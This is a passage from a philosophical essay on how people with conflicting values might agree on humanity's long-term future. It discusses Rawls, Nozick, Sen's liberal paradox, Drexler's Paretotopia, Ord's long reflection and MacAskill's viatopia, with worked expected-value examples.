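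Rawls contrasted an overlapping consensus with the truce between Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century. Each side tolerated the other only because it was too weak to win, so toleration would have ended when the balance of power changed. In an overlapping consensus, people support toleration on principle, so a group that becomes stronger has no new reason to abandon it. Such a consensus could make deals between groups more reliable, since people who accept a deal only out of self-interest would often gain by breaking it.

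Such a consensus would settle only part of the disagreement about the future. Rawls wanted principles for the main institutions of a democratic society, and these don't determine whether people should fill distant galaxies with flourishing humans or blissful minds. He also doubted that his theory covered our duties to animals and the rest of nature. He expected agreement only among reasonable citizens, who are willing to offer others fair terms and keep to them. A hedonist who wanted to turn other people's planets into homes for T's minds would not count as reasonable, so the consensus would leave out some of the people with whom it is hardest to coexist.

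### A utopia of utopias

Robert Nozick doubted that any one society could be best for everyone. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) he asked readers to imagine a single way of life that would suit Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Picasso, Moses and Gandhi. He proposed a framework in which people form whatever communities they like, try to persuade others to join, and leave if they are unhappy. A community can have strict rules that the framework could not impose on everyone. People need to agree only that nobody may force others to join a community or stop them from leaving.

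Karnofsky describes a utopia for people who live as computer programs. Each person starts in a waiting room with four doors. One leads to today's world without evils such as disease and hunger, another to constant pleasure, and the other two to worlds in between. People can arrange to return and choose again, and anyone can add a new world. Karnofsky finds this arrangement fairly satisfying, although he does not find any of the four worlds satisfying alone.

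The right to leave protects only people who can use it. T's minds feel bliss and do nothing else, so they will never ask to leave. Whoever designs a mind could also make it content with the community it was designed for. The framework therefore needs a rule about what kinds of mind people may create, which is one of the things people disagree about.

Preferences about how other people live are also a problem for the framework. Sen showed in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) that such preferences can make personal freedom conflict with unanimous agreement. In his example, two people called Prude and Lewd have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*.

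| Outcome | Prude's ranking | Lewd's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Prude reads it | 2nd | 1st |
| Lewd reads it | 3rd | 2nd |
| Nobody reads it | 1st | 3rd |

Prude would prefer that nobody read the book, but he would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, because he thinks it would do Prude good.

1. What Prude reads is Prude's business, so a liberal ranks "nobody reads it" above "Prude reads it".
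2. What Lewd reads is Lewd's business, so a liberal ranks "Lewd reads it" above "nobody reads it".
3. Both of them prefer "Prude reads it" to "Lewd reads it", so the weak Pareto condition requires that order too.

These rankings form a cycle. Sen proved that if people can have any preferences, no method can always satisfy weak Pareto, avoid cycles and give even two people control over one personal choice each.

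Nozick's framework would let Lewd read the book and Prude leave it alone, although both would prefer that Prude read it and Lewd not. Two communities could end up in the same position over a machine that produces bliss. Prude and Lewd could make a moral trade by promising each other to do what they both prefer. But someone would then have to check what each of them reads, which fits poorly with a framework meant to leave people alone.

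### Making the gains larger than the quarrel

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, hoped that people could agree on a future that is much better for nearly everyone than the present. He called it Paretotopia, after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. If technology makes the world far richer, a group can gain a lot without taking anything from other groups, and fighting for a larger share puts that gain at risk.

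Suppose two countries each own half of the world's wealth, and cooperation would make total wealth a thousand times larger. Suppose that welfare rises by one unit each time wealth increases tenfold. An equal split raises each country's welfare by three units, while taking everything would raise the winner's by about 3.3. If the loser of a fight would keep only what it has now, a country should prefer to fight only if its chance of winning is above 91%.

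People who want this future need to agree that everyone should end up better off than they are now, but they don't need to agree on what a perfect future would be like. But the argument depends on each addition to someone's wealth mattering less to them than the one before. For someone who values outcomes in proportion to resources, getting everything is about twice as good as getting half, so fighting becomes worthwhile once the chance of winning is about 50%. Groups that mainly want to be richer than their rivals may not want to share even a very large gain. Using the present as the starting point also leaves out anyone who has no power now or does not yet exist, and an arrangement could make every living person much richer while filling other galaxies with misery.

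### Postponing the choice

In *The Precipice*, Ord suggested that humanity should first make itself safe from existential catastrophe and then take as long as it needs to decide what to do with the future, a stage he called the long reflection. People need only agree to stay safe and to avoid large irreversible steps until they understand their values better.

Ord estimated that the part of the universe we can affect shrinks by about one part in five billion each year. Ten thousand years of reflection would therefore lose us about one part in 500,000 of its resources. A total hedonist could easily accept that loss if reflection made a near-best outcome even slightly more likely. But not everyone would judge the delay by the resources lost. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* distinguishes the total utilitarian view from the view that the survival of the human species matters most,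 and from the view that people who exist now or will exist soon matter most. On the last view, a long delay could be disastrous if it also delayed medical advances that would have saved people alive today.

Robin Hanson objected that a government would need enormous power to stop everyone from acting for so long. If colonists who left early could not be caught, a single ship might defeat the purpose of waiting. A government strong enough to prevent this might also lock in its own values. And people might still disagree after ten thousand years of reflection, just as Nora and Paul disagreed after hearing the same arguments in a different order.

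In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill sets out a more general goal, which he calls "viatopia". It is an intermediate stage from which society is likely to reach a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future would be like. The long reflection is one proposal for what a viatopia might look like. MacAskill compares humanity to a teenager who does not know what career she wants but knows that a good education will help, and to lost travellers who climb to higher ground before they choose a direction.

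MacAskill contrasts this approach with two others. Utopians choose an ideal society and aim for it, but people in every generation have been confident about ideals that their descendants found terrible. Other people prefer to solve the most urgent problems one at a time, which the writer Kevin Kelly called "protopianism" and Karl Popper called "piecemeal engineering". MacAskill thinks this gives too little guidance when many huge problems arrive together, as he expects with superintelligence. Someone would have to decide, for instance, whether to speed up AI to cure diseases sooner or slow it down to gain time for wiser decisions.

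The details of a viatopia start from Rawls's idea of primary goods, such as health and freedom of thought, which rational people want whatever else they want. MacAskill suggests that societies have primary goods too:

- material abundance;
- scientific knowledge and technological ability;
- the ability to avoid war and other destructive competition;
- the ability to gain from trade;
- very low risks of catastrophe.

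MacAskill adds conditions that would help a society choose well. A wide range of futures should remain possible, people should be able and willing to reflect on their values, and better arguments should win in the long run. The decision-making process should help people achieve what they value, and no one should be able to overturn these arrangements easily. He calls the list provisional and leaves a more concrete description for later essays.

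*Viatopia and Buy-In* argues that most people are satisficers, who are content once they have met their main needs and desires. A rich and safe society might therefore win wide support even if only a few people cared about reaching a near-best future. But people who are content may see little reason to spend centuries questioning their values.

A more basic difficulty is that "near-best" only has meaning relative to a particular view of value. A society on track for T is a viatopia for the total hedonist but a disaster for someone who holds the bounded view. A society with an even chance of reaching T or C is not much better as a shared goal, since each would expect to get only about half of what was possible. A society likely to reach the mixture of C's people and T's minds would be a viatopia for both. So when reflection does not bring people's values together, the ability to trade may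 matter more than the other items on MacAskill's list.

People can also agree to aim for a viatopia but disagree about how to build it. A commenter on the essay thought markets would mostly bring one about if governments prevented monopolies and taxed harms to third parties. Someone who believes markets reward the wrong values would choose quite different institutions. Still, a disagreement about how to keep the peace is usually easier to investigate than one about whether T is better than C.

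### Which aims most people share

All these proposals rely on people sharing at least some aims. The most likely candidates are avoiding extinction, avoiding vast suffering and keeping options open. The table gives rough judgements about how supporters of each of five views would treat these aims.

| View | Avoid extinction | Avoid vast suffering | Keep options open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total hedonist | Yes, if happiness is likely to exceed misery | Yes, unless it brings more happiness | Yes, until T is secure |
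| Bounded, ignoring misery | Yes | Indifferent, if it affects nothing else | Yes, until C is secure |
| Misery counts 1,000 times | Only if misery is likely to be very rare | Yes, almost always | Only if it does not make dystopia too likely |
| Only people alive now matter | Yes, for their sake | Yes, if they would suffer | Mostly while they are alive |
| The human species matters most | Yes | Only if it threatens the species | Yes, if humans stay in control |

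Avoiding extinction has support in every row, but two of the views attach a serious condition to it. Suppose extinction scores 0%, and survival gives a 90% chance of an excellent future, scored at 100%, and a 10% chance of a dystopia. If one person scores the dystopia at −100%, survival has an expected score of 80%. If another gives suffering more weight and scores the dystopia at −1,000%, survival has an expected score of −10%, slightly worse than extinction, even though the two people agree on the probabilities.

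If people could reduce the chance of dystopia to 5%, survival would be worth 90% to the first person and 45% to the second. Both would then want humanity to survive, so work against vast suffering can create agreement about extinction. This would not persuade someone who thinks that no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering and that a future without such suffering is impossible. That person could still oppose killing people to bring about extinction, because they may think it is wrong even if extinction would be the better outcome.

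People also disagree about how much suffering is too much. A commenter on the utilitarian author's post claimed that utilitarians would not worry much about 10³⁰ suffering people in a universe with 10⁴⁰ flourishing ones. A utilitarian reader called that outcome extremely awful. Only one person in ten billion would be suffering, so on a view that subtracts weighted misery from happiness, this universe would be a strong utopia unless misery counted more than 500 million times as much as happiness. But 10³⁰ people is a hundred billion billion times Earth's present population, and some people think that no number of happy strangers makes that much suffering acceptable.

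Even aims that people share can conflict. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that technology may eventually make mass destruction so easy to cause that civilisation is likely to collapse unless governments can watch and control people much more closely. *Call for submissions choice of futures survey questions* points out that if this is true, people can't have continued technological development, freedom from state oversight and a high degree of safety all at once. Most people would like all three but would disagree about which to give up.

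Keeping options open still requires value judgments, although nobody has to say which option is best. Some options are terrible, and most people would want to close those permanently. MacAskill's list includes arrangements that nobody can easily overturn, so even a viatopia would prevent some choices to protect others.

Postponing a decision also changes who makes it. Suppose a group that favours C controls most of the world now and could bring C about, but thinks there is a 20% chance that C is worthless. If it acts now, its expected score is 80%. If it waits 200 years, it will know for certain which future is best, but faster-growing rivals will have reduced its chance of getting its way to 30%. If it expects nothing of value when they win, its expected score from waiting is 30%, so the knowledge does not make up for the lost control. A small group that expects to grow has reason to favour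 waiting. The two groups could fix their shares of power now and postpone only the decision about how to use it, but that would deny everyone born later the option of dividing power differently.
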